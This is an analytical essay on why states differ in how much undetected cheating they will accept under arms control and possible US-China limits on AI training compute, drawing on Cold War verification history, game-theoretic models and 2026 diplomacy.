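# Why states differ in their tolerance of undetected cheating on AI limits

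## What it means to tolerate undetected cheating

A government that signs an arms control agreement takes some risk that the other side will cheat undetected, because no satellite, sensor or inspector catches everything. Governments have differed widely in how much of that risk they will accept, sometimes when judging the same treaty on much the same evidence. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem, because researchers and some politicians want rival states to restrict the development of the most powerful systems, and any such restriction would be hard to check. Nearly all the practical experience with this problem comes from arms control. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no verified limit on AI development between them.

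### Seven inspections or three

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, including underground ones. Distant seismographs could record an underground explosion, but the readings could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It asked for seven visits a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed three. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) points out that both numbers were political judgments and that neither came from a seismologist.

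Seismology alone could not have settled how many inspections were enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a hundred ambiguous tremors occur in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they reach one. Seven visits would have about a 53 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and three visits about a 27 per cent chance. Better seismographs would leave fewer ambiguous tremors and raise both figures. But the calculation doesn't show how high the chance needs to be. Three visits would satisfy someone who thinks a one-in-four chance of exposure would deter Moscow, but even seven might not satisfy someone who thinks a single missed test could be disastrous.

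Daley treats both numbers as judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, which fits the American number better than the Soviet one. An inspection reassures the country that sends the inspectors, but it also gives them a chance to spy on the country that receives them. Khrushchev's figure of three may therefore have reflected how many foreign visits Moscow would tolerate, rather than how many American tests it was willing to miss. If so, the two governments could have agreed about seismographs and still disagreed about the number of inspections, because Washington was setting a minimum on what it had to learn and Moscow a maximum on what it would expose.

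The two governments failed to agree on a full test ban, with inspection procedures and treaty language also in dispute. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed later that year, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, the one category that required intrusive checks. Neither government had to accept more risk or more inspectors, because the ban covered only tests they could already observe from outside. The drawback was that both went on testing underground for decades.

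### Monitoring, verification and tolerance

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, as the seismographs did in this story. Verification is the further step of judging, from that information and any other evidence, whether the state is keeping the agreement. The same seismic trace can satisfy one analyst and alarm another, so better monitoring does not automatically produce agreement about compliance.

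Undetected cheating covers any violation that the other side never discovers or discovers too late to respond usefully. Lateness matters a good deal for AI. A government that learns of a secret nuclear test a month afterwards can still resume its own testing, but one that learns of a prohibited AI system after the developer has finished and copied it has, as Daley puts it, information and not a warning.

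Intrusiveness is how much access and information the inspected state must give up for verification. Seven visits were more intrusive than three, and letting inspectors roam would have been more intrusive than confining them to a borehole.

The detection probability, *d*, is a government's estimate of the chance that a violation would be detected in time. Tolerance is the highest chance of missing a violation, 1 − *d*, that the government would accept and still join. A government that would sign only if it expected to catch at least nine violations in ten has a tolerance of 10 per cent. Two governments with the same tolerance can still disagree about a treaty, because one believes its instruments would meet the standard and the other does not. The percentage also means little unless the violation is specified. For an AI agreement, Daley asks how large a hidden project the monitors must be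 able to find, with what probability, and how quickly. A government might accept the risk of missing one small underground explosion but not a series of large ones. Its tolerance depends on what it would gain from the agreement and what it would lose from a missed violation, and a short formula can express this trade-off.

### Why a public demand is a poor guide

A government's negotiating position is an unreliable guide to how much undetected cheating it would tolerate. A delegation that asks for seven inspections may be willing to accept five and ask for more to leave room for compromise. Or its government may be unwilling to accept the treaty with any number of inspections, and find a demand for strict verification easier to defend in public than open opposition.

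Daley takes an example from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification: the debate over a comprehensive test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. This was physically possible, but whether a state could do it secretly depended on uncertain assumptions about the geology, the digging, the containment of the blast and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of the ban could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters could emphasize how hard this would be and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with some objections exposing real defects and others amounting to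 "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

A government's response to better monitoring is partial evidence of whether it sincerely fears missed violations or wants no agreement. If its fear is sincere, it should ask for less access as its instruments improve, or at least stop asking for more. A government that wants no agreement will find another gap to object to. This test is far from reliable, because a sincere government also has grounds to raise its demands if evasion techniques are improving at the same time, which is likely in AI.

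Modest demands for verification are just as hard to interpret. A state that makes them may have a high tolerance for undetected cheating, or it may be very confident that its own spies would detect cheating. It may also be planning to cheat and want to avoid being caught, since it will usually have to accept the same verification it demands of its rival.

### The kinds of AI limit

An AI limit is an agreed restriction on developing or using AI. Most detailed proposals would limit compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it. Developers train a model by processing enormous quantities of data on thousands of specialised chips, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A training-compute cap would forbid any run above an agreed size. Size is only a proxy for danger, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms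 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it because the science of AI safety is too immature to support a rule that directly targets dangerous systems.

A declaration rule is less restrictive than a cap. In the version Daley examines, the United States and China would announce every training run above a threshold in advance and open it to monitoring. Declared runs of any size would be lawful, so development would continue, but each side would have warning of what the other was about to build. Daley considers this agreement weaker than a cap but still useful, provided that neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

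Restrictions on research would target methods instead of machines, for example by forbidding work on techniques that make training more efficient. The case for them starts with the fact that the same amount of compute produces more capability as training methods improve, so a developer could obey a compute cap and still build the kind of system it was meant to prevent. Developers can also gain new abilities without a new training run by giving a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem. Neither is cheating if the agreement covers only training compute. Some politicians want to go further than any of these schemes. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

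Checking a compute cap begins with finding the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave, and chips that report their own location. They would rather track chips through the narrow supply chain than search for secret buildings. The operator of each data centre would then record what its chips did, and a verifier would re-run a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. The operator would also have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. For declared runs, Daley imagines a joint secretariat that compares tamper-evident records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach. Research is harder to monitor, because a small team with a new idea needs no distinctive building. Monitors would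 probably have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart think could support many kinds of claim, including claims about how a developer works.

Nobody knows how likely these measures would be to detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart judge verification likely to be feasible for many agreements, but they assume strong political will, and in 2024 they thought most of the methods still needed years of research. They also warn that a cheat could spread one large run across many sites, perhaps with only about 5,000 chips in each, so monitors might have to cover fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones. Wider coverage makes the scheme more intrusive. A data centre that trains a commercial model may also serve intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and Daley notes that a monitor there could learn how fast a state can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks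 are. Engineers are working on inspections that reveal less, but nobody has shown that these would work against a determined state.

### US-China talks up to November 2026

Washington and Beijing are not yet arguing over numbers of inspections. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The May meeting seems to have produced more on trade than on AI. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists the results of the first two meetings together: new bodies for trade and investment, a tariff deal, a longer trade truce and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

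In September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first dialogue on AI between the two sides, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. It was the first within their trade negotiations; officials had held separate AI talks in Geneva in 2024. At the Washington summit, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue, on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In its statements, the US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*,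 the China specialist Paul Triolo argues that before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system that obliges its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on.

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen and the next round of the officials' dialogue were both due in November. The presidents met, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI and not to let AI control major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the same day, but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).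 The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the officials' dialogue for 27 November. No report confirming that it took place, or describing a result, has come to light.

The dialogue and the incident channel don't restrict what either country may build or use. The understanding on military decisions is closer to an AI limit because it would restrict a use of AI, but it rests mainly on Bessent's word. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included it. In the summary given by volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Until the two governments answer that, neither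 can define a violation or estimate its chance of missing one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

None of the announced measures covers training runs, compute or research, and none provides for verification. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which he wants American laboratories to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan also thought that Trump found it easier to approve any talks because he was confident in the American lead.

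## A simple model of how much cheating a state can accept

The model below uses five quantities to represent the trade-off between the gain from an agreement and the loss from a missed violation. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and governments don't publish anything like it.

### The acceptance formula

Let *B* be a government's gain from a working agreement, such as money saved on an arms race or a lower chance of a disastrous accident. Let *C* be the harm from allowing inspections, since inspectors disrupt work and see things they could report home. The government believes that the rival will cheat with probability *q*, and that its own monitors would catch the cheating in time with probability *d*. If they don't, the government suffers *L*, the extra harm from keeping its promise while the rival broke the same one. *L* excludes harm the rival would have done without any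 agreement. Treating the rival's intentions as a probability is an old approach. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a state that wants to comply and is unsure whether its partner does.

The chance that the rival cheats and gets away with it is *q*(1 − *d*), so the expected loss is *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. The government joins if this is no more than its net gain:

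*q*(1 − *d*)*L* ≤ *B* − *C*

Dividing both sides by *qL* gives the government's tolerance:

tolerance = (*B* − *C*) / (*qL*)

Any result above 1 counts as 1, since a chance can't exceed 100 per cent.

Suppose *B* = 10, *C* = 2, *L* = 100 and *q* = 0.2. The net gain is 8 and *qL* is 20, so the tolerance is 40 per cent and the government needs a detection probability of at least 60 per cent. A more pessimistic government makes the same estimates except that it expects the rival to cheat with probability 0.8. Its tolerance is 8/80, or 10 per cent, so it needs a detection probability of at least 90 per cent. Monitors with a 75 per cent chance of success would satisfy the first government but not the second, even though the two agree about how good the monitors are. A government that put *q* at 0.05 would join with no monitoring.

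If *C* is larger than *B*, the government loses by joining even if it is certain to catch every violation. Khrushchev's limit of three inspections a year may have reflected this kind of worry. In such cases, negotiators would have to make the inspections less revealing or offer some additional benefit.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but a rival that expects exposure is less likely to cheat. Suppose the pessimist's *q* fell in proportion to the chance of escaping detection, from 0.8 with no monitoring to zero with perfect monitoring. The pessimist would then need a detection probability of about 68 per cent instead of 90. Wittman's *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989) analysed both countries' behaviour together, so that the likelihood of cheating changes with the ability to detect it. How far to rely on this effect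 was disputed during the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that Washington had relaxed its standards in the 1970s partly on the assumption that the mere possibility of detection would deter Moscow.

The quantities are also hard to measure. Beaumont, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control*, found that the values the usual methods of game theory assign to outcomes are hard to justify. The problem is worse for AI. Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that there is no mature science for predicting improvements in AI in the same way. A government would therefore have to guess both *L* and how soon it must catch a violation.

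A single *d* also implies that monitors either detect a violation or don't. According to *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, evidence of cheating comes in degrees. A gap in a data centre's records, for example, might justify a question but not withdrawal from a treaty. The formula doesn't account for such cases or for false alarms.

Governments may not reason this way. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued during the Cold War that political attitudes to verification tend to follow wider shifts in relations between states. The formula still helps to locate a disagreement, since two officials who both say they want "strict verification" may disagree about how honest the rival is or how much damage one missed violation would do.

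### Why inspection can endanger the inspected state

The formula's most serious simplification is to treat *C* and *d* as independent, when the access that raises one often raises the other. Suppose the pessimist asks for enough access to reach 90 per cent detection and has to grant the same access in return, which raises its *C* from 2 to 6. Its net gain falls to 4 and its tolerance to 5 per cent, so 90 per cent detection is no longer enough.

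Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this link is the main obstacle to arms control. They reason that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. They therefore model one state that might arm secretly and another that might respond by arming or going to war. Monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the second would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

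If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible in their model, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. The arming state benefits from the agreement and would lose that benefit if exposed, so a high enough risk of exposure deters it from cheating. When inspections also reveal military secrets, the state can safely allow only a limited amount of openness. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that, the two sides can't make a deal that relies on inspectors, but they can still agree to limit whatever each can observe from outside with satellites or spies.

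Iraq is their most dramatic case. By 1996 it had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

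Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspection and there would have been no war. This seems too strong, because by their own account Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which might have been reason enough to resist permanent inspection. But the recordings are good evidence that fear for the regime was one of Iraq's motives.

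The period between the world wars offers a cleaner comparison, because the same governments limited some weapons and not others. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) restricted large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see them. Talks on armies and air forces produced no agreement. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits would have required inspectors. The Allies had already supervised Germany's disarmament closely, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. Britain nevertheless refused similar inspections at home, which would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". He worried about France as well as Britain's enemies, because if the French learned how weak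 Britain was, they might stop trusting its promise to defend them against Germany.

The trade-off was explicit from the start of the Cold War. A CIA report of 1951 observed that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would disclose more American secrets. During negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous, because they had decided that their generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence. In the formula, the Soviet Union's *C* fell partly because its leaders revised their estimate of what inspectors would learn.

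Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large arms races, but the figure doesn't indicate how often states would have reached an agreement without it.

### Dual-use technology

How much an inspection gives away depends partly on the technology. Inspectors enforcing a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs would visit a few large plants, but those enforcing a ban on making that material into weapons could have to visit many military bases. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) develops this observation into a general theory. Because nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, the paper classifies technologies by two properties.

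Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, where its owners put it and how quickly they could convert it. Monitors need more access to reach a given *d* when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes inspectors more likely to learn about things the agreement doesn't cover, so the same access comes with a higher *C*.

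| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Secrets at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct, with few uses | Easy | Few | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements |
| Hard to distinguish, with few uses | Hard | Few | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Distinct, with many uses | Easy | Many | Warships: agreements without inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, with many uses | Hard | Many | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970: failed talks |

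Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, and split some of them into periods because the technology changed, which made 29 cases. By their own grading, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Some of the grades are generous. For instance, Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support, although they mention no attempt to limit them in their summary of the results.

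Histories of particular technologies are more persuasive because they show the prospects for agreement changing with the technology. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had found that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so Washington demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better spy satellites. In a separate study, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles and space rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Either change would have raised *d* without raising *C*, and both probably helped.

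Space technology went the other way. Early satellites had few uses, and the purpose of each was fairly clear. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many other tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much. A government that simply didn't want a ban might have said the same. The records of the earlier talks are stronger evidence that verification was a real concern, because American officials were privately worrying about it while the Carter administration was seeking a ban.

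Nuclear technology shows that states will accept intrusive inspections when these put little else at risk. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on inspectors. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use these inspectors for industrial espionage. But the secrets they worried about belonged to the civilian nuclear industry, and they could see an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

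### Where AI compute fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, in that article and in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI from outside, with any difference hidden in the code. They also expect AI to spread through so many weapons and industries that neither side would let the other examine it. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, likewise argues that counting and capping weapons is the wrong model for AI because AI is a general-purpose capability.

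These judgments concern AI systems and their military uses. Compute is a separate question, and Vaynman and Volpe's data don't cover it because they exclude components such as microprocessors. A cap on training compute would apply to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a comparable option for the 1930s, a ban on all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to check than a limit on military vehicles, but countries would have had to give up their cars and lorries. Similarly, a compute cap would make cheating easier to detect but lower *B*, because it would also stop useful civilian work.

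Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden run from permitted computing. Daley places frontier compute between missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, and biotechnology, in which a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is fairly easy to find because it draws a lot of power and needs cooling and specialised equipment, but it is much harder to establish from outside what the chips are computing. Integration is high in either case, because commercial and secret government work can share a data centre. A limit on the number of chips would therefore resemble a limit on warships, except that chips are far easier to hide. Limiting what the chips do would come closer to the dead zone.

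Better technology may not solve this problem, though the case for that is an argument rather than a finding. Daley argues that the analytical tools that help a monitor recognise a forbidden run would also help it infer secrets from seemingly harmless data. A series of reports on chip use could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with stronger AI. A state that foresees this will hand over less, which leaves the other side less certain and inclined to ask for more. Improved monitoring could then leave the two further from agreement, because *C* might rise faster than *d*.

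The other side of the calculation, *B*, may be changing too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would probably be willing to bear lower verification costs for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority. It added that the gap might narrow as the risks became more pressing, which would raise *B*.

### Do more dangerous weapons receive stronger verification?

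Other things being equal, a more dangerous weapon means a larger *L* and a lower tolerance, so governments should insist on stronger verification for it. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) checked this against 31 agreements from an Uppsala University database. It scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence, whether inspections happen automatically, the provisions for national technical means (a state's own satellites and other sensors), and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. The first two features carried the most weight.

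Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than agreements on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored only 18.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for the high-risk group. START I, the 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to politics: two rivals with equal reason and ability to demand strict checks tended to get them, while agreements among many states had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best predictor of the type of inspection was whether an agreement had two parties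 or many.

Both results come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and are best read as preliminary. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, although they built a tool that lets readers change them. They give no margin of error for the 14-point gap. Their score measures which checks an agreement provides for, not how likely they are to catch cheating. The interwar naval treaties would score very low because they had no inspections, even though the governments that signed them were confident of spotting an extra battleship. A collection of agreements also can't include cases in which governments wanted strong verification, couldn't get it and signed nothing. If those cases often involved the most dangerous weapons, the 14-point gap understates the link between danger and the demand for verification.

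## Beliefs about the rival's intent

The two governments in the earlier worked example differed only in their estimate of *q*, the probability that the rival would cheat. The one that put it at 0.2 needed a 60 per cent chance of detection, while the one that put it at 0.8 needed a 90 per cent chance. Inspectors cannot measure *q*, so a government has to infer it from some theory of why the rival arms. Scholars have argued for decades over whether rivals arm mainly out of fear or to gain something.

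### Fear and gain

The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out both views in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Scholars usually call them the spiral model and the deterrence model, although an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, notes that Jervis wrote only of "deterrence".

The spiral model starts from the security dilemma, in which what a state does to protect itself often makes other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would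 allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the Germans knew that the British fleet could already cut off their colonies and trade.

Under the model's other premises, a government knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. It therefore sees the rival's build-up as unprovoked hostility and responds with threats or more weapons. These frighten the rival into behaving more aggressively, and the first government concludes that its response was too mild. Two states with only minor differences can reach the brink of war this way. The handout attributes the misperception partly to wishful thinking and partly to patriotic schoolbooks, which leave people unaware that their country has given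 others reason to fear it. If the model is right, conciliation is safer than threats.

The deterrence model has nearly opposite premises. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists five. The rival is highly expansionist, and the two sides have few interests in common. The rival understands that the defending state is content with the status quo, so it isn't acting from fear. It sees concessions as weakness and expects a state that gives way on one issue to give way on others. On these premises, firmness is safer than conciliation. A concession leads the rival to demand more, and it may then dismiss a serious warning and start a war by going too far.

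Glaser argues that this pair of models leaves out some important kinds of rival. He separates two features that the models combine: whether a state is "greedy", meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether it feels insecure. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. He thinks the most important omission is the state that is both greedy and insecure. He adds that evidence of aggression doesn't settle which model applies. To refute the spiral model, historians who show that Germany wanted to expand in 1914 and deliberately provoked the war must also show that Germany wasn't driven by insecurity.

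A rival's aims can also change. Glaser notes that this can happen when a different faction gains influence, even if no leader changes his mind. Similarly, Jervis points out that leaders who sincerely support an agreement can't bind their successors. Even a government that understands its rival's current aims perfectly has to guess *q* for the rival's future leaders.

### The verification each view requires

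If a fearful rival cheats, it does so as a hedge against suspected cheating by the other side. In effect, it is applying the acceptance formula with its own estimate of *q*. If China were such a rival, the United States could make Chinese cheating less likely by opening American data centres to Chinese inspectors, even if this didn't improve American monitoring of China. Inspections would have to reassure both governments, and each would need to believe that the other wasn't using them to prepare an attack. A moderate probability of detection might then be enough. False accusations would be damaging, however, because they would confirm the rival's suspicion that the inspections were a pretext.

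A rival that seeks gain will cheat whenever cheating pays. Suppose an undetected violation is worth *G* to it, and getting caught in time would cost it *P*. Cheating pays if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dP*, so deterring it requires

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *P*)

where *d* is the rival's own estimate of its chance of getting caught. If *G* is 10 and *P* is 30, a detection probability of 25 per cent is enough. Even Khrushchev's three inspections, with their 27 per cent chance of finding a test in the earlier hypothetical example, would have met that standard. But suppose the rival believes there is only a one-in-six chance that anyone would actually impose the penalty. Its expected cost falls to 5, and the detection probability must be 67 per cent. If it expects no penalty at all, only certain detection will deter it. People who hold the deterrence model tend to demand very good monitoring, but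 by their own premises much of the problem is that the rival doubts the defender's resolve, and better sensors don't cure that.

A rival that is both insecure and greedy calls for both approaches, but they conflict, because a penalty severe enough to deter greed may also increase fear. Glaser observes that a state facing such a rival can need the same policies as a state that is unsure which of the two models applies. In either case, one reasonable compromise would be for the state to give the rival the same access it demands for itself, and to reserve severe penalties for clear violations.

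A state can demand strict verification without having a low opinion of its rival. Jervis argues that states that can withstand being cheated find it easier to trust others and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions plain, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong powers on its borders, and by the time it was sure of an aggressor's intentions it would already have been in grave danger. In the formula, Austria had a larger *L*, the loss from a missed violation, so it could have insisted on far more reassurance than Britain even if the two had the same view of Austria's neighbours.

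### How one event divides observers

Suppose monitors find an unexplained two-day gap in the records of a rival's data centre, and two officials agree that such a gap is twice as likely if the rival is a determined cheater as it is if the rival is honest. Under Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, each official should double the odds that the rival is a cheater. The first official, who started at 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4), moves to 33 per cent (2 to 4). The second, who started at 70 per cent (7 to 3), moves to 82 per cent (14 to 3). They are still 49 percentage points apart, even though they have seen the same evidence and agree about what it means.

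The gap in the records would nevertheless change only the trusting official's decision. This example assumes that a determined cheater always cheats and an honest rival never does, and it keeps the earlier figures of 8 for the net gain from the agreement and 100 for the loss from a missed violation. The gap raises the detection probability that the trusting official requires from 60 to 76 per cent, but raises the suspicious official's requirement only from 89 to 90 per cent. If monitors are 75 per cent reliable, the trusting official would join before the gap but not after it, and the suspicious official would refuse in both cases. A single ambiguous event can therefore do the most damage by losing the support of people who were willing to sign.

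Real officials may disagree about whether a cheater is twice as likely as an honest state to leave a gap. Someone who holds the spiral model will expect a frightened state to hide things for many reasons, as Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons left to hide. If honest and dishonest rivals are equally likely to leave gaps, a gap is not evidence of cheating, and an estimate of 20 per cent stays at 20 per cent. A suspicious official who thinks a cheater is four times as likely as an honest state to leave a gap will move from 70 per cent to 90.

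### Why good conduct may not reassure

Good conduct should reduce suspicion only if a cheater would be less likely than an honest state to behave that way. If a cheater would be just as likely to welcome inspectors for a few years, to make the other side relax, then an official who starts out 70 per cent sure that the rival intends to cheat can reasonably remain so after the rival welcomes them.

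The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how a state could escape this problem. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model as a game between two players. Each player is either benign or hostile, doesn't know which the other is, and chooses whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates while the other doesn't loses 1, and if neither cooperates both get 0. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other does. For a hostile player these two payoffs are reversed, so it prefers to exploit a partner who cooperates.

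Kydd defines trust, *t*, as the probability that the other player is benign. If the game has only one round, a benign player can expect a payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from refusing, so cooperation is worthwhile only if trust is at least 50 per cent. Kydd's solution is to play twice, with lower stakes in the first round. Those stakes must be high enough that a hostile player would rather exploit its partner immediately than cooperate and wait, but low enough that a benign player can risk being exploited. If both conditions hold, only benign players cooperate in the first round, and they can safely trust each other in the second.

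With these payoffs, if trust (*t*) is below 50 per cent, the first round's stakes must be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times those of the second. If trust is 20 per cent, the range is 40 to 67 per cent of the second round's stakes. Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however mistrustful they are. But the range narrows as trust falls. If trust is 10 per cent, it is only 20 to 25 per cent, and governments would struggle to design a first agreement that precisely.

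An easy first step on an AI limit may therefore be a poor test of a rival's intent. A state planning a secret training run could honestly declare its ordinary runs for years. Stopping a valuable run and letting the other side confirm it would reveal more, because a hostile state would be giving up something it wanted. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose often unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans that Soviet aims had changed.

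Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model by having people play it in a laboratory. Cooperative gestures worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted, but the players cooperated less often than his model implied. Even the most credible gestures left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also made reassurance significantly harder, although in the model a suitable choice of stakes overcomes it. Laboratory subjects aren't governments, but other research gives some reason to expect officials to have similar difficulty. In the survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans saw the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. *The Price of Peace* (2019) also challenges the assumption that a costly gesture has an obvious meaning, because people more readily accept information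 that fits what they already believe.

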